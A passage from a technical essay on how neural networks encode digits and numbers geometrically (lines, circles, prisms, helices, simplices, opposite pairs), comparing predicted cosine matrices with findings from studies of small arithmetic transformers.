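The angle between two digits depends only on their difference. With T = 10, consecutive digits are 36 degrees apart, and the row of cosines for 0 is 1, 0.81, 0.31, −0.31, −0.81, −1, −0.81, −0.31, 0.31, 0.81. Each following row is the same list moved one place to the right, with the last entry wrapping round to the front, so the matrix is circulant. It has bright diagonal stripes, including in the two corners where 0 is paired with 9.

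A number line cannot produce this pattern. The cosine rises again once two digits differ by more than 5, so 0 is as close to 9 as it is to 1. The angles also no longer add up, since 0 and 5 are 180 degrees apart and 5 and 9 are 144 degrees apart, but 0 and 9 are only 36 degrees apart. No scalar code allows the angles among 0, 3 and 7, which are 108 degrees between 0 and 3, 144 degrees between 3 and 7, and 108 degrees between 0 and 7.

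The ten points average to the centre of the circle, so centring removes the offset b and leaves the circle unchanged. If b is at right angles to the circle and has length β, the raw cosine between the vectors for n and m is (β² + r² cos(2π(n − m)/T)) / (β² + r²). A large offset can therefore make the cosine between 0 and 5 positive, even though they are opposite each other on the circle. This opposition is present in the code before centring, unlike the two blocks of the centred number line, which centring creates.

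Shorter periods put the digits in a different order. With T = 5, the digits n and n + 5 land on the same point, so the ten digits form five pairs. No two pairs are exactly opposite, because a regular pentagon has no opposite corners. With T = 2, the sine is zero for every whole number and the cosine alternates between 1 and −1, so the circle collapses into a single axis:

x_n = b + r(−1)ⁿu.

A parity axis puts the even digits on one side and the odd digits on the other. After centring, every cosine between digits is 1 or −1. This is a scalar code, since one coordinate stores everything, but the coordinate does not rise with n. A rising code would keep neighbouring digits together except at one boundary. Clusters of even and odd digits therefore rule out a number line, while clusters of 0–4 and 5–9 do not.

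Neighbouring numbers need not be similar in a circular code. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe a transformer that adds numbers modulo 113, keeping only the remainder after division by 113. Its embedding of a number a mainly uses the functions sin(w_k a) and cos(w_k a), where w_k = 2πk/113 and k takes a handful of values. Five of these values matter in the rest of the network: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If the circles for these five values had equal radii, the cosine between the embeddings of consecutive numbers would be the average of cos(2πk/113) over the five, which is −0.39.

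Such a code suits modular addition because the network can score each candidate answer c by cos(w_k(a + b − c)). The score is largest when c equals a + b up to a multiple of P, and computing it requires only differences in angle. Several frequencies work better than one because their waves all peak at the correct answer and partly cancel elsewhere.

Word statistics also give a reason to expect circulant matrices. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) considers words for evenly spaced values, such as the months. If how often two of these words occur together depends only on the interval between their values, the coordinates of their embeddings are Fourier features, the sines and cosines of the formula above. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the argument to other symmetries and obtains circles when the statistics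 stay the same under a cyclic shift, such as moving every month forward by one.

For digits, a cyclic shift requires the step from 9 to 0 to be like the step from 8 to 9. This holds for the last digit of a sum, since 9 + 1 ends in 0, but not for a digit's size. By the same reasoning, a network would naturally use a circle where it calculates the last digit and a line where it compares quantities. The two papers derive their results for word embeddings, so extending them to the middle layers of an arithmetic network is only a plausible guess.

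### The pentagonal prism

A network can use several periods at once. A parity axis and a circle of period 5, placed at right angles, give

x_n = (h(−1)ⁿ, r cos(2πn/5), r sin(2πn/5)).

The even digits form a pentagon at height h and the odd digits form a second pentagon at height −h, so the ten digits are the corners of a pentagonal prism. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) describes this prism in a small multiplication model. Each digit is directly above or below the digit 5 away from it, because a shift of 5 is a full turn of the circle and also switches between even and odd.

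With h = r, the cosine between two digits is the average of the parity cosine and the period-5 cosine. The table lists the centred cosine for each difference between digits. Differences of 6 to 9 repeat the values for 4 to 1.

| Code | 1 apart | 2 apart | 3 apart | 4 apart | 5 apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle, period 10 | 0.81 | 0.31 | −0.31 | −0.81 | −1 |
| Circle, period 5 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 |
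| Parity axis | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Prism (parity and period 5) | −0.35 | 0.10 | −0.90 | 0.65 | 0 |
| Prism plus a circle of period 10 | 0.04 | 0.17 | −0.71 | 0.17 | −0.33 |

In the prism, 0 and 3 are nearly opposite, while 0 and 4 are close together. Moving from 0 to 3 changes the parity and covers three fifths of a turn, which leaves the two digits 144 degrees apart on the circle. The move from 0 to 4 keeps the parity and covers four fifths of a turn, so the two are neighbours on the same pentagon, whose corners in order are 0, 4, 8, 2 and 6.

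The prism would pass a test for odd and even clusters. An even digit has an average cosine of 0.375 with the other even digits and −0.5 with the odd ones. But the cosines within each cluster vary between 0.10 and 0.65, while a pure parity axis would make them all 1.

Some of these predictions depend on the proportions of the prism. Let w be the share of each vector's squared length that lies on the parity axis, so that h = r means w = 0.5. The cosine for digits 5 apart is 1 − 2w, which can take any value from −1 to 1. For digits 3 apart it is −0.81 − 0.19w, which is at most −0.81. The prism therefore predicts nearly opposite directions for 0 and 3 whatever its proportions, but a right angle between 0 and 5 only when w = 0.5.

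The full activations can have different cosines from the prism shown in a three-dimensional plot. Bai and colleagues reconstruct the final layer of their model from a constant, a parity term and circles of period 5 and period 10, but the plotted prism uses only the parity term and the period-5 circle. If the parity term and the two circles had equal weight, the cosine between 0 and 4 would drop from 0.65 to 0.17, as in the last row of the table. The constant would raise all the raw cosines, but centring would remove it.

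### The helix

A helix combines a line with one or more circles, so that the digits climb as they turn. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, define it for a number a as

h(a) = C·B(a)ᵀ,

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/T₁), sin(2πa/T₁), …, cos(2πa/T_k), sin(2πa/T_k)].

The list B(a) contains the number itself and a cosine and sine for each of k periods, and the columns of the matrix C give each entry its direction and strength. One period gives an ordinary helix, shaped like a coiled spring. Several periods that share one linear direction give what is called a generalized helix. The version for pretrained language models uses the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. This makes nine functions, but the sine of period 2 is zero for every whole number, so at most eight dimensions are used.

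For a concrete prediction, take a line with steps of 1 and a circle with a radius of 3 and a period of 10, all at right angles. The line and the circle then contribute about equally to the spread of the digits. After centring, the cosine is

((n − 4.5)(m − 4.5) + 9 cos(2π(n − m)/10)) / (√((n − 4.5)² + 9) √((m − 4.5)² + 9)).

The cosines of 0 with the digits 1 to 9 are 0.92, 0.66, 0.22, −0.31, −0.68, −0.77, −0.66, −0.52 and −0.44. They fall and then rise, as on a circle, but recover only partly because the line separates 9 from 0. The matrix is no longer circulant, since consecutive digits have a cosine of 0.92 at the end of the range (0 and 1) and 0.76 in the middle (4 and 5). These figures assume perpendicular directions, and Kantamneni and Tegmark report that the directions of their circles are mostly perpendicular.

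A line combined with a parity axis is the special case with period 2. It arises in practice: Yao, Hang and Xu (2026), in *Context Staircase*, trained a model on addition from very small initial weights and found that its number embeddings first formed an ordered line and later separated into odd and even. For the digits 0 to 9, the centred code is

x_n = (s(n − 4.5), h(−1)ⁿ),

where s is the step along the line. Replacing n by 9 − n reverses the sign of the first coordinate. It also reverses the sign of the second, because n and 9 − n always have different parity. Each digit is therefore exactly opposite the digit that adds up to 9 with it: 0 and 9, 1 and 8, 2 and 7, 3 and 6, 4 and 5. This holds for any s and h. Someone who found these five opposite pairs in a network might conclude that it had learned about complements to 9, when a line and a parity axis would be enough to produce them.

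### A separate direction for every value

At the other extreme from the line, a network can give each digit its own direction:

x_n = b + a_n,

where a₀ to a₉ are perpendicular vectors of length 1 and b is at right angles to all of them. Every pair of digits has the same raw cosine, β²/(β² + 1), which is 0 without an offset and 0.5 if the offset has length 1. After centring, every pair has a cosine of −1/9, or −0.11. The ten points form a regular simplex, the shape in which every corner is equally far from every other, like a triangle or a tetrahedron. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, obtain the same shape by removing the direction (1, 1, …, 1) from a set of perpendicular axes, which is also what centring does here.

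The off-diagonal entries of the centred matrix are all equal, and swapping any two digits leaves the matrix unchanged. Such a code records which digit is present, but not that 3 is nearer to 4 than to 9. A linear probe can still recover every value exactly, so its accuracy does not reveal that this information is missing.

A probe can also make a simplex look like a circle. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) compares an ordinary T-way probe, which tests whether T remainders are linearly separable in T − 1 dimensions, with a circular probe, which learns a map into two dimensions and classifies each number by its angle. The circular probe is the stricter test because it uses only two dimensions. But a linear map can send the corners of a simplex to any positions, so if the embeddings formed a simplex with one corner for each remainder, the probe could still arrange them in order around a circle.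 Success with a circular probe therefore doesn't prove that the embeddings themselves form a circle. The cosine matrix distinguishes the two codes because it is flat for the simplex and striped for the circle.

A simplex takes nine dimensions for ten digits, and one more for each additional value. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) study how a language model counts the characters in a line of text. They argue that N perpendicular dimensions are inefficient for counts from 1 to N and that a single dimension is not expressive enough. Their alternative is a curve that bends through a small number of dimensions.

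The ten-digit simplex shows what such a compromise does to the cosines. Its nine dimensions are equivalent to four circles, with periods of 10, 5, 10/3 and 5/2, and one parity axis. Suppose a network keeps only the circles of periods 10 and 5, with equal radii. The cosines for differences of 1 to 5 are then 0.56, −0.25, −0.56, −0.25 and 0. Nearby digits become similar, digits at middle distances have negative cosines, and the cosine rises again for the most distant ones. Gurnee and colleagues call such ripples ringing. Their counts lie on an open curve instead of a ring, so the exact values would differ. In either case, squeezing many values into a few dimensions can produce negative cosines at middle distances, even between values that have no special relation.

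### Threshold categories

A network that only needs to know whether a digit is large may store a category in place of the value. If c(n) is the category of the digit n, the code is

x_n = b + a_{c(n)},

with one vector for each category. Take two categories, 0–4 and 5–9. All the digits in a category have the same vector, and centring makes the two vectors exactly opposite. The cosine matrix is identical to that of the centred number line, entry by entry, even though one code distinguishes ten values and the other only two.

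The centred vectors of the number line have lengths of 4.5, 3.5, 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5 on each side, while those of the two categories are all equally long. Cosines ignore length, so the centred cosines can't distinguish the two codes. Moving the threshold between the categories doesn't help, because a number line with a curved scale can also split the digits at any point. The raw cosines can distinguish the codes, since two digits in the same category have a raw cosine of exactly 1, while a number line with an offset gives every digit a slightly different direction.

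Three categories are easier to recognize. Suppose 0–2, 3–6 and 7–9 have perpendicular vectors of equal length. After centring, the cosine between the middle category and either of the others is −0.57, and the cosine between the lowest and highest is −0.35. The cosine matrix has three blocks, with negative cosines between every pair of blocks. A centred scalar code can't produce this pattern, because at least two of any three digits must lie on the same side of the mean (unless one lies exactly at the mean and has no direction).

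A network could also use a thermometer code, which gives each threshold its own direction and represents a digit as the sum of the vectors for the thresholds it reaches. The digit 3 would then be the sum of the vectors for "at least 1", "at least 2" and "at least 3". With nine perpendicular threshold vectors of equal length, the centred cosine is 0.81 between 0 and 1 and −0.58 between 0 and 9. The digits are in order, every step has the same length, and a linear probe can recover the value exactly by adding up the thresholds. But the code has rank 9 and no two digits are opposite, because each step goes in a new direction.

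### Opposite pairs

Networks may also use opposite directions to save space. Researchers speak of superposition when a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues studied it in small networks that compress a list of features x into fewer dimensions as h = Wx and then try to recover the list as

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b),

where b is a bias that the network learns and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero.

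With two features and one dimension, the network can use W = [1, −1], so h = x₁ − x₂. When only the first feature is present, h is 1, and when only the second is present, h is −1. The two outputs before the ReLU are h and −h, and the ReLU sets the negative one to 0, so the network recovers either feature perfectly when it appears alone. When both features are present, h is 0, the same as when neither is, so the network recovers neither.

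The benefit therefore depends on how rarely the features occur together. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate this benefit for two independent features that each equal 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The ReLU readout accounts for 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, or about 95% at p = 0.05. The best linear readout accounts for half, whatever p is. They conclude that a feature can be present even when a linear probe for it scores low.

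A digit has only one value at a time, so a network can store two of its values in opposite directions without losing information. The ten values would fit into five dimensions as five opposite pairs. If all ten were equally common, a ReLU readout could identify each one exactly, but a linear regression for "this digit is a 3" would explain only 1/(2 × 0.9), or 56%, of the variance. For a carry-in that is always 0 or 1, one opposite pair is the whole code, with h equal to 1 for one value and −1 for the other. A linear readout is then also exact, and the pair is indistinguishable from a two-point number line.

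Training can produce such arrangements. Elhage and colleagues trained networks to store four features in two dimensions. The features came in two pairs, and at most one feature of each pair was present at a time. The networks placed the two features of each pair in opposite directions. Opposite pairs were also common when the features were independent and equally important. In models with 30 dimensions, the number of dimensions per stored feature stayed at one half over a wide range of sparsity because the features had formed opposite pairs.

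The cosine matrix for ten digits in five opposite pairs has one −1 in each row and zeros elsewhere off the diagonal. Centring removes any shared offset but otherwise leaves the matrix unchanged, because the vectors in the pairs add up to zero. Saving space does not explain which digits are paired, because all ten digits are equally mutually exclusive. If n is always opposite n + 5, a circle of period 10 is a more specific explanation, provided the other cosines fit. If n is opposite 9 − n, a line with a parity axis is a more specific explanation.

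Correlations in the data can also change the arrangement. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) trained networks on twelve features with cyclic correlations, like those among the months, and found that some ReLU networks used the correlations to arrange the features instead of relying on the ReLU to remove interference. Shi and colleagues advise considering the training objective and the statistics of the features when interpreting an observed shape. The toy results make opposite pairs a plausible code for exclusive values, but they do not imply that an arithmetic transformer with dozens of spare dimensions will use them.

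The table below lists the predictions for all these codes. An offset at right angles to the rest of the code adds one to the rank of the raw vectors.

| Code for the digits 0–9 | Rank after centring | Centred cosines | Effect of centring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number line, or any rising scalar code | 1 | Two runs of consecutive digits, 1 within and −1 between | Turns a smooth matrix into two opposite blocks |
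| Parity axis | 1 | Even and odd digits, 1 within and −1 between | Removes the offset |
| Circle of period 10 | 2 | Circulant, with −1 for digits 5 apart | Removes the offset |
| Pentagonal prism, equal weights | 3 | Circulant, with −0.90 for digits 3 apart and 0.65 for digits 4 apart | Removes the offset |
| Line and parity axis | 2 | −1 for digits that add up to 9 | Removes the offset and moves the zero of the line to 4.5 |
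| Helix of period 10 | 3 | High near the diagonal, with a partial recovery at large distances | Removes the offset and moves the zero of the line to 4.5 |
| One direction per value | 9 | −0.11 for every pair | Lowers all pairs equally, from 0 or more |
| Two categories | 1 | Two blocks, 1 within and −1 between | Makes the two categories opposite |
| Three categories | 2 | Three blocks, all negative towards one another | Makes the cosines between blocks negative |
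| Thermometer code | 9 | Falls with distance, from 0.81 (0 and 1) to −0.58 (0 and 9) | Makes the cosines between distant digits negative |
| Five opposite pairs | 5 | −1 for one partner and 0 for the rest | Removes the offset |

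## Circles and prisms in small transformers

Small transformers trained from scratch on modular arithmetic usually place numbers on circles. One small multiplication model places the ten digits on a pentagonal prism, and other models learn to add without any visible circle for the last digit. Most of this evidence comes from Fourier spectra, which measure how strongly a set of vectors repeats at each period. Only one study below compares the directions of individual values by cosine.

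### Modular addition as rotation

The standard example is the transformer that Nanda and colleagues trained in 2023 to add numbers modulo 113. It has one layer with four attention heads, a 128-dimensional residual stream and an MLP with 512 neurons. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon fitted those pairs perfectly but failed on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

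The embeddings have noticeable strength at only six of the 56 possible frequencies, five of which the rest of the network uses. On the circle for frequency 14, each step from one number to the next is 14/113 of a full turn, so 0 and 1 are about 45 degrees apart. The numbers 0 and 8 are only about 3 degrees apart, because eight steps make 112/113 of a turn.

Circles make modular addition easy because a full turn leads back to the same point. If the ten digits are spaced 36 degrees apart on a circle, 7 is at 252 degrees and 8 is at 288 degrees. Their angles add up to 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180 degrees. The digit at 180 degrees is 5, the last digit of 7 + 8 = 15.

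A transformer can't simply add the two vectors to get this result, because the sum of two vectors does not have the sum of their angles. It needs products of their coordinates:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb),

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb),

where w is the angle of one step. Nanda and colleagues found that the attention and MLP blocks compute these products approximately. They projected the MLP activations onto the ten directions that the output weights read, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. In every case, the matching function of a + b explained more than 93% of the variance.

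They also found that removing the five key frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved it. When they replaced the network's output scores with a formula that contains only the five frequencies, the loss on unseen pairs fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. This is strong evidence that the network uses its circles. A cosine matrix of the embeddings could still mislead, because the sixth frequency would affect the angles even though the network makes little use of it.

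### The Clock and the Pizza

Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, credits Zhong and colleagues (2023) with naming this algorithm the Clock and with discovering an alternative, the Pizza. Both start from numbers on circles. The Clock adds the two angles, while the Pizza averages the two vectors. The average of two points on a circle of radius 1 is

cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

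The second factor depends only on the sum. It sets a line through the centre of the circle, and the midpoint of every pair with that sum lies on the line.

If the ten digits are spaced evenly around a unit circle, the pairs 2 + 3 and 1 + 4 have midpoints at 90 degrees, at distances of 0.95 and 0.59 from the centre. The midpoint of 7 and 8, whose sum also ends in 5, is at 270 degrees, on the opposite side of the centre. To give all three pairs the same last digit, the network must treat opposite sides alike, for example by taking absolute values. An MLP block can do this because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

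The Pizza works poorly for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 0 and 5 is the centre, which lies on every line, so it gives no information about the sum. With an odd modulus such as 113, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some are nearly so, and the vector from the centre to their midpoint is short. Using several frequencies helps because a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is usually not on another.

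The score for each candidate answer c shows which algorithm a network uses. In the Clock algorithm, the score depends only on cos(w(a + b − c)). In the Pizza algorithm, this term is multiplied by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, so the correct answer gets a lower score for some pairs (a, b) than for others with the same sum. The cosine matrix of the embeddings can't distinguish the two algorithms, because the input circles may be identical.

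Other training runs on modular addition have produced embeddings that look like lines, grids or Lissajous curves, the looping figures made by plotting two waves of different frequencies against each other. These shapes are compatible with Fourier features. A network with five circles of equal radius has ten axes of equal spread, so principal component analysis may plot an axis of one circle against an axis of another, which gives a Lissajous curve. When the curve crosses itself often enough, the points on it can look like a grid. If the network represents only the cosine of a frequency and not the sine, the points fall on a line, and n and −n share a point.

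### A cosine matrix for numbers modulo 23

In *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning*, Altabaa, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured the angles themselves. Their networks receive a list of equations, such as x₇ = 20, x₄₂ = 2 and x₂₃ = x₇ + x₄₂, and must calculate every variable modulo 23. The network they analysed has two transformer layers with 16 attention heads and 256 dimensions. It applies these layers repeatedly, and each pass solves equations that depend on the results of the previous one. They trained it on problems with up to 32 variables, and it completely solved 99.98% of larger problems with up to 128 variables. They selected it as the best of several runs with different random seeds, so other runs may have a less tidy geometry.

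After each pass, this network converts its vectors into discrete labels, including a value from 0 to 22. It then looks up a learned vector for each label before the next pass. Each value therefore always contributes the same vector, so there is none of the within-group spread that complicates most cosine measurements.

To solve an equation with three variables on the left, the second layer copies their values to the position of the answer. It uses a separate group of attention heads for each variable, with three heads for the first, two for the second and five for the third. Each group multiplies the vector for a value by its own weight matrix. Altabaa and colleagues applied each group's matrix to the vectors for all 23 numbers and two special labels, "empty" (not yet calculated) and "N/A". They then computed the cosine between every pair of the 75 resulting vectors.

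Within one variable, the cosines between the vectors for the 23 numbers form an approximately circulant matrix, as they would on a circle, so 22 and 0 are about as similar as 0 and 1. The vectors for the two special labels are nearly perpendicular to the number vectors and to each other. Vectors for different variables are also nearly perpendicular, even when they represent the same number.

These cosines are between vectors calculated from the weights, but those vectors probably match the activations when the network runs. Altabaa and colleagues compared the actual output of each head group with the vector calculated for the correct value, and the cosine was usually close to 1, though it dropped to nearly 0 in a few failed cases. Averaging cosines over real activations should therefore give almost the same matrix, as long as the average covers only the outputs of one head group, because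 the full residual stream contains other components that would change the angles.

Because the directions are nearly perpendicular, the network can add the three vectors and still recover each value. If a network placed two digits on the same ten-digit circle and added their vectors, opposite digits would cancel. The pairs (1, 6) and (2, 7) would both give the zero vector, although their sums are 7 and 9. If the second digit had its own circle in a perpendicular plane, the vector sum would have four coordinates and all 100 pairs would be distinct. The next block could then read either digit without interference from the other.

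The circulant pattern is stronger evidence of a learned arrangement than the near-zero cosines between variables, because it would be very unlikely to arise by chance. In 256 dimensions, three head groups with unrelated weights would look nearly perpendicular anyway, so training may only have needed to avoid making the groups alike. There are also more than enough dimensions for the groups to be perpendicular, since 75 vectors can span at most 75 of the 256.

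The MLP block then has to calculate the sum. Its input contains a separate term for each variable, and no linear map can turn these into a wave in x + y + z. Altabaa and colleagues ran the network on all 23³ combinations of values and took a three-dimensional Fourier transform at several points in the block. The constant component was largest at first, but components in which all three variables have the same frequency grew stronger towards the output, as expected if the network computes terms such as cos(2πa(x + y + z)/23) for several frequencies a. Of the network's 40 errors in about 23,000 test examples, 30 occurred in the MLP calculation and only one in copying a value.

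### The prism in a multiplication model

Bai and colleagues found the pentagonal prism in a transformer with two layers and four attention heads, trained from scratch to multiply two four-digit numbers. The network writes the product from right to left. They trained it with implicit chain of thought, in which the early examples include written intermediate steps. They removed more of these steps in each epoch until only the problem and the answer remained. The network got every product in the test set right. An identical network trained by ordinary fine-tuning, without the intermediate steps, got about 1% of products and about 81% of individual digits right. Enlarging it to 12 layers did not help.

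The prism appears in a principal component plot of the final layer, at the position where the network predicts the third digit from the right. The first axis separates even digits from odd ones, and the next two axes show the pentagons. Bai and colleagues support the plot with their fit to six functions of the digit, which are a constant, a parity term, and a sine and cosine for each of the periods 5 and 10.

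They applied this fit to three sets of numbers. For the embeddings, each dimension supplies ten numbers, one per digit. For the final layer, they took the dot product of its vector with each of the ten digit embeddings, which gives ten numbers for each problem. They treated the output weights of the last MLP block similarly. The median R², the share of the variation among the ten numbers that the functions explain, was 0.84 for the embeddings, 0.95 for the MLP weights and 0.99 for the final layer.

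Six functions can explain much of the variation in ten numbers by chance. The constant doesn't count toward R², so five functions are left to fit nine degrees of freedom, and random numbers would give an average R² of 5/9, or about 0.56. A final layer that gave one digit a high score and all the others the same low score would get exactly that value. The result of 0.99 is therefore convincing, while 0.84 shows a clear but less complete Fourier structure in the embeddings. Bai and colleagues also report a perfect fit after adding the two remaining circles, but that makes ten functions, which can fit any ten numbers exactly.

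The fits establish which periods matter but not how strong each is relative to the others, so they don't determine the cosines between digits. Bai and colleagues don't report those cosines.

The same plot for the fine-tuned network shows no obvious pattern. The network's failure at multiplication does not fully explain this, because the plot is for the third digit, which the loss curves show it eventually learned. It may have learned to predict the digit with a different code. There could also be a prism along axes with less spread, which a plot of the first three components would not show. Fitting the six functions to this network would help distinguish these possibilities, but Bai and colleagues report fits only for the successful network.

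Bai and colleagues also trained a third network on ordinary examples, with the additional target of predicting an intermediate sum for each column. It reached 99% accuracy, and its attention patterns resemble those of the first network. They do not report whether it has a prism, which would help show whether the prism results from learning multiplication or is specific to implicit chain of thought.

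This model also combines digits differently from the one that works modulo 23. In its first layer, a single attention head often attends to two digits i and j, one from each factor, and its output is approximately

αA_i + (1 − α)B_j,

where α is the share of attention on the first digit, and A_i and B_j are the vectors that the head produces for the two digits. Both digits pass through the same weights, so apart from the effect of position, the ten vectors A and the ten vectors B have the same arrangement. Bai and colleagues' plots show clusters within clusters: a large shape for one digit, with a small copy of the same shape around each of its corners for the other.

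If we average the outputs over all problems where the first digit is 3, do the same where the second digit is 3, and centre each set, then by the formula the two vectors should point the same way, with a cosine of 1. The corresponding cosine modulo 23 is close to 0. The vectors would differ in length unless α is one half. The mean pairwise cosine would be weaker for the digit that receives less attention, because the other digit would add more spread to its groups.

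### Why some addition models lack a digit circle

Whether training on addition produces a circle for the last digit depends on how the numbers are split into tokens. *Convergent Evolution* trained transformers with about 300 million parameters from scratch on addition alone. These are far larger than the models above but small compared with current chatbots. Their tokeniser gives each number from 0 to 999 its own token and splits longer numbers into several. In one version of the task, the numbers had up to nine digits. In the other, both numbers and their sum were at most 999, so each was a single token.

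When a transformer was trained on nine-digit addition, a circular probe identified the last digit of a token from its embedding with 84% test accuracy. After three-digit training, the same kind of probe reached 11%, and guessing would give 10%. Linear probes for remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 were nearly perfect after nine-digit training and near chance after three-digit training. The nine-digit result held for two optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a network's weights during training.

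The difference comes from whether the sums wrap round. To add 123,456 and 700,800, a network with three-digit tokens has to add 456 and 800, write 256 and carry 1. Each output token is therefore a sum modulo 1,000. These networks also use the same vectors to read a token and to score it as a possible output, so learning to produce modular answers directly shapes the embeddings. In three-digit addition, the sum never reaches 1,000, so nothing wraps round and a number line would be enough.

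Among the three-digit networks trained with the same optimiser, one suddenly generalised to new sums and another never did. The one that generalised still had no clear code for the last digit, so a transformer can learn addition without one. Lack of data probably does not explain these results, because training repeated each of the roughly 500,000 possible problems about 1,000 times.

A further experiment changed only the tokeniser. On six-digit addition, three-digit tokens led to clear codes for remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10, while six-digit tokens did not. This supports the explanation, but a six-digit tokeniser needs up to a million number tokens. Each appears far less often in training, which could explain part of the difference.

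The base of the number system also affects which periods appear. Six-digit addition in base 10 produced separable remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10, and base 15 produced them modulo 3, 5 and 15. In base 16, the spectrum had peaks at arbitrary frequencies, and the probes stayed at chance. *Convergent Evolution* attributes the difference to factorisation: 10 and 15 are each the product of two numbers with no common factor, so addition in those bases splits into two smaller problems, but 16 can't be factored this way.

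I doubt that this is the whole explanation. Nanda and colleagues' network learned circles for 113, which is prime, also at frequencies that look arbitrary. Such a circle gives every number its own position, but a linear probe can't use it to separate even from odd numbers. The base-16 network may therefore have circles that probes for small remainders can't detect. So may some of the three-digit networks, whose spectra had peaks at frequencies unrelated to the last digit. The 11% score rules out only a clear circle for the last digit.

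### Circles in an unexpected order

A cosine matrix can look random because its rows are in the wrong order. Nguyen used the same one-layer architecture and training settings as Nanda and colleagues but changed the task from addition to multiplication modulo 113. The numbers run from 1 to 112, leaving out zero because multiplying by it always gives zero. The network grokked between epochs 9,000 and 14,000 and then answered all unseen problems correctly. Nguyen took the Fourier spectrum of its embeddings in numerical order and found the strength spread almost evenly over all frequencies. Earlier studies had found similar spectra and concluded that multiplication requires every frequency.

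The numbers 1 to 112 can also be ordered as powers of 3 modulo 113. The list begins 3, 9, 27, 81, 17, 51, 40, 7, 21 and includes every number once before repeating. A number's discrete logarithm is its place in this list, so 3 has logarithm 1 and 7 has logarithm 8. Multiplying two numbers adds their logarithms. For example, 2 has logarithm 12, so 2 × 7 has logarithm 20, and the twentieth number in the list is 14. Because the list repeats after 112 steps, multiplying these numbers modulo 113 is equivalent to adding their logarithms modulo 112.

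Nguyen sorted the embeddings by discrete logarithm and recalculated the spectrum. Frequencies 2, 8, 47 and 56 now stood out. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 for a perfectly even spectrum and close to 1 for a concentrated one, rose from 0.07 to 0.58. Of the 512 MLP neurons, 496 had more than 85% of their strength at a single frequency, compared with none in the usual order. The network appears to apply the Clock algorithm to logarithms.

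On the circle for frequency 2, the numbers 7 and 21 are next to each other, about 6 degrees apart, because their logarithms are 8 and 9. The numbers 7 and 8 are opposite each other, because the logarithm of 8 is 36 and a difference of 28 is half a turn. Someone who expected consecutive numbers to have similar vectors would see no pattern.

Frequency 56 gives an axis that separates even logarithms from odd ones, instead of a circle. Of the four frequencies, only 47 distinguishes a number a from 113 − a. The logarithms of these two numbers always differ by 56, which puts them at opposite points on the frequency 47 circle but at the same point for each of the other three frequencies. If all four frequencies were equally strong, the cosine between the two numbers would be (1 + 1 + 1 − 1)/4 = 0.5.

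Reordering can produce false discoveries, because some pattern will appear in almost any matrix if enough orders are tried. Nguyen avoided this by deriving the order from the task. Starting from another number whose powers run through the whole list would only rename the frequencies, so Nguyen had little freedom to choose a favourable result. In follow-up experiments, Nguyen found four to seven key frequencies for each of ten primes between 59 and 113. For 113, about 80% of random seeds gave the same mechanism. The networks in the remaining runs may have found other solutions, as can happen with addition.

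### What spectra reveal about cosines

Fourier spectra and cosine matrices are closely related. Suppose N centred vectors of equal length represent the values 0 to N − 1 on a cycle, and let p_k be the share of their total squared length at frequency k. The average cosine between values that are d steps apart on the cycle is

Σ_k p_k cos(2πkd/N).

A spectrum therefore determines the average along each diagonal stripe of the cosine matrix, but not whether the entries in a stripe are equal, as they must be in a circulant matrix. In Nguyen's network, the steps are differences between logarithms, so each stripe contains pairs of numbers with the same ratio modulo 113.

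The table shows how much each study reveals about the angles.

| Study | Main measurements | Information about angles |
|---|---|---|
| Nanda and colleagues | Fourier spectra and tests that remove frequencies | Averages for each difference |
| Altabaa and colleagues | Cosine matrix and Fourier transforms | Every pair of values |
| Bai and colleagues | Principal component plots and Fourier fits | Which periods are present |
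| *Convergent Evolution* | Fourier spectra, linear and circular probes | Averages for each difference, and whether the last digit is readable |
| Nguyen | Fourier spectra in logarithmic order and principal components | Averages for each ratio |

A peak in the spectrum also does not guarantee that the corresponding remainder can be read from the embeddings. *Convergent Evolution* compared a transformer with an LSTM, an older type of network that processes text one token at a time, after training both on the same web text. The LSTM's number embeddings had a stronger peak at period 10 than the transformer's, but a linear probe could not recover the last digit from them. A probe on the transformer's embeddings scored 85 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

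The spectrum at period 10 measures how far apart the averages for the ten last digits are, but not how much numbers with the same last digit differ. In the LSTM, that variation was large along the directions that separated the averages. Adding residual connections, which pass each layer's input forward alongside its output, reduced the problem and raised the LSTM's score to 39.

Even an ordinary number line has some strength at period 10, although no peak stands out there, because the average position differs slightly between last digits. *Convergent Evolution* constructs a one-dimensional code that places n at A times its last digit plus B times the number formed by its other digits. With A = 1 and B = 10, this is n itself. Among the numbers 0 to 999, those ending in 0 then average 495, those ending in 1 average 496, and so on up to 504 for those ending in 9. But the numbers with any given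 last digit are spread over almost the whole line, and the paper's proof implies that no linear classifier can identify the last digit with more than 10.9% accuracy.

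## Clusters, rings and opposite directions for carries, sums and signs

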